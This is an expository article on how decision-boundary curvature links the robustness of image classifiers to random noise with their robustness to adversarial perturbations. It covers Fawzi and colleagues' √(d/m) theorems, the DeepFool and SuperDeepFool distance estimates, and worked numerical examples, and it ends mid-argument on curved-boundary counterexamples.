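# Decision-boundary curvature and the relation between random-noise and adversarial robustness

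## What are random, semi-random and adversarial perturbations?

An image classifier maps the pixel values of an image to a label, such as "cauliflower" or "artichoke". A perturbation is a change to those pixel values, and the classifier's robustness at a given image is the size of the change needed to alter the label. Random noise usually has to be strong to do this, often strong enough to spoil the picture for a human viewer. An adversarial perturbation, which an algorithm computes from the classifier itself, can alter the label while staying invisible. Researchers have compared the two since 2013, and theoretical work that began in 2016 connects them through the shape of the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images that separates one label from another.

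A typical classifier of photographs takes images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colour channels, so each image is a list of 150,528 numbers, and this count is the input dimension, d. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that if the decision boundary is flat enough, a random perturbation has to be about √d times (here, 388 times) as long as the smallest adversarial one to change the label. They illustrated this with a photograph of a cauliflower that the network VGG-F relabels "artichoke" under either kind of perturbation, with the random noise clearly visible.

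Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured the same contrast on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. An adversarial attack (an algorithm that searches for a label-changing perturbation) succeeded on 94.2% of images for the network ResNet50 and 97.1% for VGG19. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times as long as the adversarial one. At least one of them changed the label for only 2.5% of the images on ResNet50 and 1.4% on VGG19.

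### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier with L classes computes L score functions, f₁ to f_L, and labels an image x with the class that has the highest score. The image is a point in d-dimensional space, and a perturbation r is an arrow from x to x + r. The arrow's length is the Euclidean norm ‖r‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm adds up over all the pixels, so it can be large even when each pixel changes only slightly. Noise that shifts every entry independently, with standard deviation σ, has a length of about σ√d. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, faint noise with σ = 0.01 has a length of about 3.9 on a 224 × 224 RGB image.

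The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. Much of the theory uses pairwise boundaries, where two classes i and j have equal scores, f_i(x) = f_j(x), whatever the other classes score. A third class may have the highest score along parts of a pairwise boundary, and crossing the boundary there does not change the predicted label. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes the overall boundary as the union of the pieces that do separate two labels. These pieces meet at corners, which can be infinitely sharp even when every piece is flat. Fawzi and colleagues therefore apply their condition on curvature, which is how much a boundary bends, only to pairwise boundaries.

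The adversarial distance of an image, r∗, is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes its label, or the straight-line distance from the image to the decision boundary. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) state that this perturbation ends exactly on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. If it met the boundary at a slant, a perturbation in a slightly different direction would reach it sooner. They concede that Euclidean length may not be what a real attacker of images would minimise, but they use it because it has a plain geometric meaning and is convenient to analyse.

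### One formula for three kinds of noise

All the regimes that Fawzi and colleagues compare come from a single definition. Let S be a subspace of the possible perturbations, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional analogue that passes through zero. The robustness of the classifier at x within S is

r∗(S) = the smallest ‖r‖ among all r in S for which label(x + r) ≠ label(x).

By convention a perturbation that lands exactly on the boundary counts as changing the label.

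If S is the whole d-dimensional space, the search has no restriction and r∗(S) is simply the adversarial distance r∗.

If S is a line in a random direction v, drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, the result is the random-noise robustness. This is the shortest distance along the line, in either direction, at which the label changes. Taking the shorter distance hardly matters when the boundary is flat, since almost every line crosses a flat boundary exactly once.

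Semi-random noise lies between random and adversarial noise. The subspace S is the span of m independent random directions, and an optimiser finds the worst perturbation within it. For example, an attacker might receive m fixed images of pure noise and choose only how much of each to add or subtract. Setting m = 1 gives random noise, and setting m = d gives the unrestricted adversary.

For a flat boundary, the semi-random robustness should exceed the adversarial distance by a factor of about √(d/m). On a 224 × 224 colour image, this factor falls from 388 at m = 1 to 123 at m = 10, 39 at m = 100 and 10 at m = 1,505, which is one per cent of all the dimensions. A perturbation ten times the size of an invisible one may well be invisible too, so being able to optimise over even a small share of the dimensions makes a large difference. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a classifier with a small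 adversarial distance is also vulnerable to noise that is overwhelmingly random and "only mildly adversarial".

A semi-random perturbation is defined by choosing a random subspace first and then an adversarial direction within it. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reverses this order for two ResNet-50 models, choosing a subspace of adversarial directions and then measuring the distance to the boundary along a random direction within it. The distances it reports describe the region around known adversarial examples. They do not test the √(d/m) prediction, which requires a subspace chosen independently of the classifier.

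### Estimating the adversarial distance

Random-noise robustness is easy to measure by picking a random direction and moving along it until the label changes, but measuring the adversarial distance requires a search over all directions. A formula gives this distance for a linear classifier, but not for a deep network. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned that formula into an attack on networks in general, which became a standard measuring tool in this literature.

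Take two classes and a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, where the sign of f decides the label. The boundary f = 0 is a flat surface (a hyperplane) perpendicular to the weight vector w. The shortest way across is

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖², with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

In two dimensions with w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 10, the norm of w is 5, so the distance from x to the boundary is 10/5 = 2 and the step is (−1.2, −1.6). Adding this step to x lowers the score by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, to zero.

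A deep network has no single w, but close to x it behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient at x, the list of rates at which the score changes with each pixel. DeepFool takes the shortest step to the boundary of this linear classifier, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of the steps, lengthened by 2% because the iteration can otherwise stop on the boundary without crossing it. With more than two classes, the algorithm takes the gap between the original class's score and each other class's score, divides it by the norm of the difference between their gradients, and steps towards the class with the smallest result. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three iterations are usually enough. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the norm of the perturbation averaged about 0.2% of the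 norm of the image. The linear formula also works inside a subspace S if w is replaced by its projection onto S, and Fawzi and colleagues used a similar iterative method for their semi-random measurements.

The adversarial distance is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label, so every successful attack gives an upper bound on it, which can be loose. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm, DeepFool, is greedy and not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later added a step that turns the perturbation towards the perpendicular to the decision boundary. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the median length fell from 0.31 with DeepFool to 0.09 with the new attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, it fell from 0.26 to 0.09 for a wide residual network.

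They also checked the right-angle property by computing the cosine of the angle between DeepFool's perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary, which would ideally be 1. The cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 on the deeper ResNet-18. DeepFool's distances are therefore probably much more accurate for small networks than for modern ones.

An error of this size matters for any measured ratio. If the random distances are accurate but the adversarial distance is measured as 0.31 instead of 0.09, a true ratio of 388 will be measured as 113. If the same solver also overestimates the distances within subspaces, the two errors partly cancel. Sutton and colleagues saw a random flip on 2.5% of ImageNet images at ten times the measured adversarial distance. That is so far below 388 times that even 2,000 attempts per image should have produced practically no flips if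 the boundary were flat. Either the attack badly overestimated the adversarial distance for those images or the boundary near them is not flat, and we can't tell which from the flip rates alone.

The smallest adversarial perturbation can be computed exactly only for small networks. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that the minimisation is NP-hard (no known method solves every case efficiently) and that existing attacks "sometimes drastically overestimate" the distance. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compares attacks with an exact solver, but could do so only for networks of roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. It points out that overestimates matter mainly when they vary between images and models, because a constant one, say 10% on every image, could be divided out. Current practice,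 described in detail by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Frontiers*, is to run several attacks and keep the shortest successful perturbation for each image, which gives a tighter upper bound on the distance but still not an exact value.

Even by the better estimate, these distances are small. A perturbation of length 0.09 spread evenly over 150,528 entries changes each entry by about 0.0002, while neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image differ by about 0.004. Random noise 388 times as long would change each entry by about 0.09, which is visible as grain.

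### The observations that led to the theory

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first compared adversarial perturbations with noise. Some of their experiments used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, on which they trained three small networks with test errors of about 2%. Perturbations tailored to each network, with a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel, raised its error to 100%. Gaussian noise of the same strength left the errors between 2.2% and 2.6%. In a separate demonstration, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

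They interpreted adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling around an image seldom hits. They suggested that these pockets might still lie close to virtually every test image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Pockets spread that densely would seem to require an intricate decision boundary.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued nearly the opposite in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In a linear model, a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can give each change the same sign as its weight, so the effects add up and their total grows in proportion to the number of pixels. For zero-mean noise, the expected value of w·η is zero for any fixed w, because positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues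 conjectured that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Their one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, is based on this idea. It gives only a rough measure of robustness, since on GoogLeNet its perturbations were about 25 times as long as DeepFool's.

They also tried noise as a defence on MNIST. A normally trained network mislabelled 89.4% of their adversarial examples. The error rate was 86.2% after training on images with one kind of noise, 90.4% with another kind, and 17.9% after training on adversarial examples. The cancellation argument explains why noise is weak, but not how a given classifier's random-noise robustness relates to its adversarial distance.

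*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds adversarial robustness by a factor proportional to √d. Unlike the later measure, its measure of random robustness was the largest radius at which no more than a chosen share of random perturbations change the label (1% in the experiments). For a linear classifier that separates handwritten fours from fives, the paper reported a robustness of 0.97 to random noise and 0.08 to adversarial perturbations. The ratio is about 12, well below √784 = 28. The 1% criterion explains the difference, because the radius depends on the few random directions that reach the boundary soonest. On a flat boundary in 784 dimensions, this should by itself reduce the factor to about 12.

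Deep networks are not linear, however, and the 2015 result did not show whether the gap would persist with a curved decision boundary. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues studied that case, replacing the 1% criterion with the distance to the boundary along a random line and adding the semi-random regime. They asked how curved the boundary could be before the √d relation failed.

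## Why must random noise be so much larger than an adversarial step when the boundary is flat?

Suppose the boundary near an image x is a single hyperplane at distance r∗, and let n be the unit vector that points from x straight towards it. A perturbation changes the label once its component along n reaches r∗, and movement at right angles to n contributes nothing. The adversarial perturbation is r∗n, which has no sideways movement at all. A perturbation that has to follow some other unit vector v advances by only v·n for each unit of its length, so it meets the boundary at a distance of

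|t| = r∗ / |v·n|.

The dot product v·n is the cosine of the angle between v and n. At 60° the cosine is 0.5, so the perturbation has to be twice as long as the adversarial one.

We can find the typical size of v·n for a random v by rotating the coordinate axes so that the first one lies along n, which makes v·n the first entry of v. The squares of the d entries add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of v·n is therefore 1/√d, and the typical distance to the boundary along v is about √d times r∗.

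In a plane, half of all lines through x run within 45° of n and reach the boundary within 1.41 r∗, but in 150,528 dimensions practically none do. In that many dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random line and n is typically 1/388, so the line is only 0.15° from parallel to the boundary.

The other class fills half of the space when the boundary is flat, but noise of moderate length still fails to reach it because nearly all of the noise is parallel to the boundary. This argument therefore doesn't depend on the rare "pockets" of adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues proposed in 2013.

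### Searching a random subspace

In the semi-random case the perturbation may be any vector r in a random m-dimensional subspace S. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto S. For r in S, the component along n is n·r = (Pn)·r, which is at most ‖Pn‖ ‖r‖ and reaches that value when r points along Pn. The shortest perturbation in S that gets to the boundary is therefore

r = r∗ Pn / ‖Pn‖², with length r∗ / ‖Pn‖.

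For m = 1 this is the formula for a single line, and for m = d the projection leaves n unchanged, so the length is r∗.

The same symmetry as before lets us rotate the axes so that the first m span S. Then ‖Pn‖² is the sum of m squared entries that average 1/d each, so its average is m/d. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) gives this argument and adds that the projected length stays close to √(m/d), with the probability of a large deviation shrinking exponentially in m. The distance to the boundary is then about √(d/m) times r∗.

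A perturbation confined to a subspace exactly perpendicular to n never reaches the boundary, however large it is. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, bound the chance that a random subspace comes near this case. Their lemma states that ‖Pn‖, the length of n's projection onto the subspace, is at least √(m/d) − t with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²d/2). For a 224 × 224 colour image, take t = 0.01 and m = 1,505, which is one per cent of the dimensions. The projection then has a length of at least 0.09 in more than 99.8% of cases, so the boundary is at most about 11 r∗ away, compared with a typical distance of 10 r∗. For m = 1 the lemma guarantees nothing, because the stated probability is negative for every permitted t.

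Mostly random noise remains dangerous because the length of the required perturbation grows only as the square root of the reduction in dimensions. If an attacker is restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions, the part of n that remains available has on average 1% of n's squared length, or about 10% of its length. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as long as the adversarial step r∗. It consists of the step r∗ along n and a sideways part of about 9.95 r∗, which makes up 99% of the squared length but does not bring the input closer to the boundary.

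Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found an adversarial distance of 0.09 for a ResNet-50. If the boundary were flat, an attacker restricted to 1,505 random directions would need a perturbation of length 0.9. That averages 0.0023 per entry, which is less than one brightness level of an 8-bit image.

Attacks on real networks exploit this. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, which queries the classifier without seeing its gradient. On ImageNet it succeeds more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with 1/228 as many dimensions as the image. A combination of these words, too faint to see, made a network label the picture "pineapple". As they point out, the subspace was not uniformly random, so √228 ≈ 15 is only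 a rough estimate of how much larger the perturbation must be than an adversarial step.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, used the linear formula to predict attack success rates. An attack of length at most ε within S succeeds when r∗ ≤ ε‖Pn‖, so the share of images on which it succeeds should depend on ε and m only through the product ε√(m/d). When the researchers rescaled ε to ε√(m/d), the success curves for attacks on a ResNet50 at different m nearly coincided.

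The ImageNet subspaces consisted of randomly chosen pixel entries, not random directions. ‖Pn‖² still averages m/d, but it stays near that average only if n is spread over many entries. If n had only one nonzero entry, a random one per cent of the entries would miss it 99 times in 100, and in those cases no change to the chosen entries would alter the label.

### The theorem for linear classifiers

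The theorem that Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2016 makes "about √(d/m)" precise for a classifier with L classes and linear scores. Choose a small failure probability δ and define

ζ₁(m, δ) = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m),

ζ₂(m, δ) = 1 / max( δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m))) ).

Then, with probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)δ over the choice of S,

√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · r∗ ≤ r∗(S) ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · r∗.

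Neither ζ₁ nor ζ₂ depends on d, and both approach 1 as m grows. At δ = 0.05, they lie between 0.8 and 1.3 when m is at least 250.

If class k has the score w_k·x + b_k, its boundary with the predicted class c is a hyperplane perpendicular to w_k − w_c. The proof starts from the closed formula for the shortest perturbation in S that reaches this hyperplane. Its length is the gap between the two scores divided by ‖P(w_k − w_c)‖, where P projects onto S. Dividing the unrestricted distance by this length cancels the gap and gives ‖Pn_k‖, where n_k is the unit vector along w_k − w_c. The proof therefore only has to consider the projection of a unit vector, not the image or the scores.

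Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace gives the same distribution of lengths as projecting a random vector onto a fixed subspace. Fawzi and colleagues could therefore use tail bounds from Dasgupta and Gupta's 2003 proof of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the result that a random projection roughly preserves the distances among a set of points, up to a common scale. For any β below 1,

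Prob( ‖Pn‖² ≤ βm/d ) ≤ (β e^(1−β))^(m/2),

and for β above 1 the same expression bounds the chance that ‖Pn‖² is at least βm/d. The quantity βe^(1−β) equals 1 at β = 1 and is smaller on either side, so raising it to the power m/2 makes large deviations rare when m is large. Setting the bound equal to δ gives an equation for β without an elementary solution. The expressions in ζ₁ and ζ₂ are simpler values that satisfy the inequality, and ζ₂ needs two of them because one is better for small m and the other for large m.

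The last step extends the result from two classes to L. The upper limit depends only on the nearest class, since r∗(S) cannot exceed the distance within S to that class's boundary. The lower limit has to account for every class, because any of their boundaries might lie unusually close along S. Adding the failure probabilities (a union bound) gives 2δ for each of the L classes and another 2δ for the nearest, for a total of 2(L + 1)δ.

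On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this sum makes the guaranteed probability negative at δ = 0.05, so the theorem gives no guarantee. A 95% guarantee requires δ to be about 0.000025. With that δ, the bounds are still tight at m = 1,505, where the semi-random distance is between 9.2 and 11.0 times r∗. At m = 1 the limits are 0.19√d and about 66,000√d times r∗. The lower limit is useful because it means that random noise must be at least 72 times as long as the adversarial perturbation, but the upper limit is too large to be useful.

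### The exact distribution for one hyperplane

For a single flat boundary, ‖Pn‖² follows a beta distribution with parameters m/2 and (d − m)/2 exactly, so bounds are unnecessary. *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025), a combinatorics paper, gives a short proof. Dividing d independent standard normal numbers by the length of the vector they form gives a uniformly random unit vector. The squared length of its projection onto the first m axes is X/(X + Y), where X is the sum of the first m squared normals and Y is the sum of the rest.

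When d is large, X + Y is very nearly d. Dividing the ratio r∗(S)/r∗ by its predicted value √(d/m) then leaves

scaled ratio ≈ √(m/X),

where X has a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. For one random direction, X is the square of a single standard normal variable Z, and the scaled ratio is 1/|Z|. Half of all values of |Z| lie below 0.674, so the median of the scaled ratio is 1.48. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a typical random line reaches the boundary at about 575 r∗, not 388 r∗.

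The mean ratio is infinite because Z falls close to zero often enough that the chance of a scaled ratio above a large value t is about 0.8/t. About one direction in 125 therefore needs more than 100√d times the adversarial distance. The average over a sample of random directions never settles and tends to rise as the sample grows. *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026), a paper in geometry, gives the general rule that the average of 1/‖Pn‖^p is finite when p is below m. The ratio therefore has a finite mean when m is at least 2 and a finite variance when m is at least 3.

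For m ≥ 3, the scaled ratio has mean √(m/2) · Γ((m − 1)/2) / Γ(m/2), where Γ is the gamma function, and its square has mean m/(m − 2). The table compares this exact baseline with the theorem's limits at δ = 0.05. The middle 90% leaves out 5% on each side, matching the failure probability the theorem allows on each side for a single boundary.

| m | √(d/m) at d = 150,528 | Median scaled ratio | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 90% | Theorem's limits |
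|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 1.48 | infinite | none | 0.51–15.9 | 0.31–33 |
| 8 | 137 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.72–1.71 | 0.58–2.40 |
| 10 | 123 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.74–1.59 | 0.61–2.22 |
| 100 | 39 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.07 | 0.90–1.13 | 0.84–1.23 |
| 1,505 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.97–1.03 | 0.96–1.05 |

At m = 1, the theorem's limits, 0.31√d and 33√d, differ by a factor of more than 100. Most of that width reflects actual variation, since the exact range spans a factor of 31. The theorem's upper limit is 33√d rather than the exact 15.9√d because the lower tail bound overstates the probability of a very small projection about twofold.

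The row for m = 8 matters for experiments on MNIST, where eight dimensions are about one per cent of the 784 pixels. If the boundary is flat, the scaled ratio should average 1.11 rather than exactly 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33 across images.

At m = 1, part of the upper tail comes from crossing points that are not possible images. With r∗ = 0.09, a random line reaches a flat boundary when the average (root-mean-square) change per entry is 0.09/|Z|. For about 7% of random directions, this exceeds 1, the full range of brightness.

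Using a quantile, such as the 1% criterion of the 2015 paper, avoids the infinite mean. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) returned to this kind of criterion, measuring the noise size at which the label changes with a chosen probability ε. For one flat boundary, this size is finite whenever ε is below one half.

Having several rival classes lowers the baseline, because the label changes at the first boundary the line meets. If two boundaries are equally near and their normals are perpendicular, the median scaled ratio at m = 1 drops from 1.48 to 0.95, and the mean becomes finite. If all 999 rival classes on ImageNet were equally near with mutually perpendicular normals, the median would be about 0.3. This case is extreme, but it shows that the theorem's dependence on L does not come only from the union bound. For large m the effect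 almost disappears, because the projections of all the normals have nearly the same length.

### The 2015 analysis and the size of r∗

Fawzi and colleagues proved the result for two classes and m = 1 in 2015, and the 2016 theorem extends it. In the 2015 result, ε is the share of random perturbations allowed to change the label. Perturbations of equal length form a sphere, those that cross a flat boundary form a cap on it, and the proof bounds the cap's area from above and below. For ε below 1/12, the ratio of random to adversarial robustness lies between √d/√(2 ln(2/ε)) and √d/√(1 − 12ε). At ε = 1%, these limits are 0.31√d and 1.07√d. They are much closer together than the 2016 theorem's limits at m = 1 because the 1% criterion ignores the directions that need the largest perturbations to reach the boundary.

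They checked this on linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a hyperplane. On photographs of airplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, the robustness was 0.94 to random noise and 0.04 to adversarial perturbations, a ratio of about 24. The exact flat-boundary value for the 1% criterion is also 24, though the measured ratio could be anywhere from 21 to 27 because 0.04 is rounded.

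The ratio alone does not determine how small r∗ is. The 2015 paper bounds the average r∗ using a "distinguishability" measure, which depends on the data and the family of classifiers but not on the training method. Take two equally common classes and a linear score w·x + b with ‖w‖ = 1 that makes no mistakes. Images of the first class lie at a distance w·x + b from the boundary, and images of the second class at −(w·x + b). Averaging over both classes cancels b and leaves ½ w·(μ₁ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean images of the two classes. For any w, this average is at most half the distance between the means. For b = 0 and an error rate R, the general bound adds 2MR, where M is the largest norm of any image.

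In an example from the paper, a classifier can have perfect accuracy but a tiny r∗. Each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and the background is very slightly brighter in the vertical class. No linear classifier could separate the classes without that difference in brightness. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels makes no errors, but a faint overall change in brightness flips its label. For 2 × 2 images and a brightness offset of 0.05, its adversarial distance is 0.1. A quadratic classifier can instead detect the direction of the line by multiplying pairs of pixels, and its adversarial distance is 0.71.

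The bound is less decisive on real data. With all images scaled to length 1, half the distance between the class means was 0.14 for handwritten fours and fives and 0.06 for airplanes and cars. The average distance from an image to the nearest one of the other class was much larger, at 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the airplanes and cars. An error-free linear classifier would therefore have to be fragile on both tasks. But the linear SVM misclassified 14.5% of its airplane and car training images, so the term 2MR alone is 0.29, about seven times the adversarial distance that Fawzi and colleagues measured.

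For quadratic classifiers, the measure compares the average products of pairs of pixels in the two classes instead of the mean images. It gives limits of 1.4 on the digits and 0.87 on the photographs. Both are larger than the distances between the classes, so they rule out very little. Fawzi and colleagues took the higher limits as a sign that more flexible classifiers could be more robust. Their measurements support this on the digits, where the adversarial distance rose from 0.08 for the linear SVM to 0.19 for a quadratic one, but not on the photographs, where it fell from 0.04 to 0.03.

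Random-noise robustness changed roughly in proportion to adversarial robustness. Although the quadratic SVM's boundary is curved, its ratio of random-noise to adversarial robustness was about 11 on the digits and 24 on the photographs, compared with 12 and 24 for the linear SVM.

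## How far can the boundary bend before the flat-boundary result fails?

The quadratic SVM that Fawzi and colleagues tested in 2015 had a curved boundary, yet its ratio of random-noise to adversarial robustness was close to that of a flat one, so the flat-boundary result can still hold when the boundary bends somewhat. The amount of bending it allows depends on how far random noise must move an image to reach the boundary. An adversarial perturbation moves the image only to the nearest boundary point, but random noise must move a 224 × 224 colour image hundreds of times as far. Over that distance, even a gently curved boundary can end up far from the hyperplane tangent to it at the nearest point. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues proved that the √(d/m) relation still holds, within somewhat wider limits, as long as the curvature stays below a certain bound.

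### Measuring curvature with balls

Pick a point p on the pairwise boundary between classes i and j. Find the largest ball that lies wholly on class i's side and touches the boundary at p, do the same on class j's side, and keep the smaller of the two radii. The smallest radius over all points of the boundary (strictly, the infimum) is q, and the global curvature is

κ = 1/q.

A hyperplane has κ = 0, because balls of any size fit against it on both sides. Suppose instead that class j occupies several separate balls of radius R and class i occupies everything else. No ball of radius greater than R fits inside class j, so κ is at least 1/R. It is exactly 1/R if the gaps between the balls are at least 2R wide. If two of the balls are separated by a gap g narrower than 2R, the largest ball that fits between them has radius g/2, and κ rises to 2/g even though neither sphere has become more curved.

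Geometers call the inverse of κ the reach, which is the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the surface. Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold*, prove that the reach of a compact surface without edges is determined either by a place where the surface curves sharply or by a bottleneck where two parts of it face each other. *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set* (2023) states a general form of a rolling theorem. If a ball of radius R can roll freely along both sides of a boundary, the boundary's reach is at least R.

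Bottlenecks can make κ large even when the boundary is flat. If class j occupies a flat slab of thickness w, the boundary consists of two parallel hyperplanes, and noise reaches the nearer one exactly as if the other did not exist. But the largest ball that fits in the slab has radius w/2, so κ is 2/w. A small dent in the boundary also raises κ for every image, even those far from it.

This worst-point definition works only for pairwise boundaries. The full decision boundary can have corners, and no ball inside a corner can touch its tip, so κ would be infinite there even for a linear classifier.

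### How far the boundary drifts from its tangent

Let x be the image and x∗ the nearest boundary point, at distance r∗. The tangent hyperplane at x∗ is the flat boundary from the previous argument. A semi-random perturbation that reaches this hyperplane moves the image r∗ towards it and about r∗√(d/m) parallel to it.

A formula of Federer's, which Aamari and colleagues use as the basis of their estimator, limits how far the true boundary can be from the tangent at that point. At a distance s from x∗, a surface has departed from its tangent by at most s² divided by twice the reach, or κs²/2. With s = r∗√(d/m), the departure is at most about

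κ r∗² d/(2m).

The distance the perturbation must cover towards the boundary may be larger or smaller than r∗ by this amount. The perturbation's length changes in the same proportion, so the relative error of the flat prediction is about κ r∗ d/(2m).

If a boundary has a radius of 1,000 r∗ and an attacker has 1,505 random dimensions out of 150,528, the sideways movement is 10 r∗, the boundary drifts by 0.05 r∗, and the flat prediction is off by about 5%. For a single random direction, the sideways movement is 388 r∗ and the same calculation gives a drift of 75 r∗. That drift is too large for the estimate to be meaningful as a correction, but it shows that the flat prediction has failed.

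### The theorem for curved boundaries

Let r_k be the distance from the image to its pairwise boundary with class k, r_k(S) the distance within the random subspace S, and κ the global curvature of that boundary. Suppose that

κ ≤ 0.2 m / (ζ₂ r_k d).

Then, with probability above 1 − 4δ,

(1 − 0.625 κ r_k ζ₂ d/m) √ζ₁ √(d/m) ≤ r_k(S)/r_k ≤ (1 + 2.25 κ r_k ζ₂ d/m) √ζ₂ √(d/m).

The factors ζ₁(m, δ) and ζ₂(m, δ) are the same as in the theorem for linear classifiers, and setting κ to zero gives the same limits as that theorem. At the largest permitted κ, the two brackets equal 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 and 1 + 0.45 = 1.45.

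A corollary covers a classifier with L classes. If every class that is near enough to matter satisfies the curvature condition, then

0.875 √ζ₁ √(d/m) r∗ ≤ r∗(S) ≤ 1.45 √ζ₂ √(d/m) r∗

with probability above 1 − 4(L + 2)δ. A class is too far away to matter if r_k is at least 1.45 √ζ₂ √(d/m) r∗, the upper limit itself. Without this exemption the condition could never hold for a class that shares no boundary with the predicted one, since r_k is then infinite.

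The condition depends on the product of κ and the distance to the boundary, so the units of pixel brightness don't affect it. A given boundary meets the condition more easily for images close to it. If training doubles an image's distance from the boundary without changing κ, the product doubles.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof replaces the unknown boundary with a sphere. For the upper limit, it uses the ball of radius R = 1/κ that touches the boundary at x∗ from class k's side. Every point of this ball belongs to class k, so a perturbation that reaches the ball has crossed the boundary. The distance to the ball along S is therefore at least the distance to the boundary. For the lower limit, the proof uses a ball of the same radius on the image's side. The perturbation cannot cross the boundary before it leaves this ball.

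In either case a plane through x, x∗ and the perturbation cuts the sphere in a circle of radius R, because the plane contains the sphere's centre. This reduces the problem to two dimensions. Let θ be the angle between the perturbation and the shortest path to the boundary, and write r for r_k. The perturbation would reach the tangent after a length of r/cos θ. When the image is outside the circle, it reaches the circle after

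(R + r) cos θ − √((R + r)² cos² θ − 2Rr − r²),

and when the image is inside, after

√((R − r)² cos² θ + 2Rr − r²) − (R − r) cos θ.

Fawzi and colleagues simplify these expressions in a lemma. If r is less than R, the length is at most a fraction 0.625 κr tan² θ shorter than the tangent length. If tan² θ is also at most 0.2/(κr), the length is at most a fraction 2.25 κr tan² θ longer than the tangent length.

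The next step applies the linear theorem to the tangent hyperplane. With high probability, 1/cos² θ is at most ζ₂d/m, and tan² θ is smaller. The curvature condition in the theorem keeps tan² θ below 0.2/(κr), as the lemma requires. Substituting ζ₂d/m for tan² θ then gives the brackets.

A further lemma shows that the shortest perturbation to a sphere and the shortest perturbation to its tangent both lie along the projection onto S of the direction from x to x∗, even when S has more than one dimension. The circle and tangent can therefore be compared along a single line.

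The extension to several classes works as in the linear case, apart from the exemption. A class beyond the exemption distance cannot invalidate the lower limit, because its closest point is farther away than the perturbation that reaches the nearest class. The proof adds a failure probability of 2δ for each half of the theorem, but 2δ in total would be enough because both halves depend on the length of the same projection.

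The constants are loose. For lines almost parallel to the tangent, the exact expressions at the edge of the condition give errors of +13% and −8%, while the bounds allow +45% and −12.5%. When R = 550 r∗ and the attacker is restricted to a typical random subspace of 1,505 dimensions, the exact distance to the boundary is 9.2 r∗ if the image is inside the sphere and 11.1 r∗ if it is outside. A flat boundary would give 10 r∗, and the corollary's limits at δ = 0.05 are 8.4 r∗ and 15.2 r∗.

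### Two spheres that break the relation

Two examples show that some boundaries break the √d relation at about the curvature the condition suggests. So although its constants are loose, the condition seems to have the right order of magnitude rather than being far too strict.

In the first case, the image lies inside a ball of radius R that contains its whole class, at a distance r∗ from the surface. A line through the image leaves the ball at two points, and the distances from the image to these points multiply to 2Rr∗ − r∗², by the power of a point theorem. The shorter distance therefore cannot exceed √(2Rr∗) in any direction. When R is well below d r∗, a typical random line leaves the ball at about this distance, because it is almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the surface.

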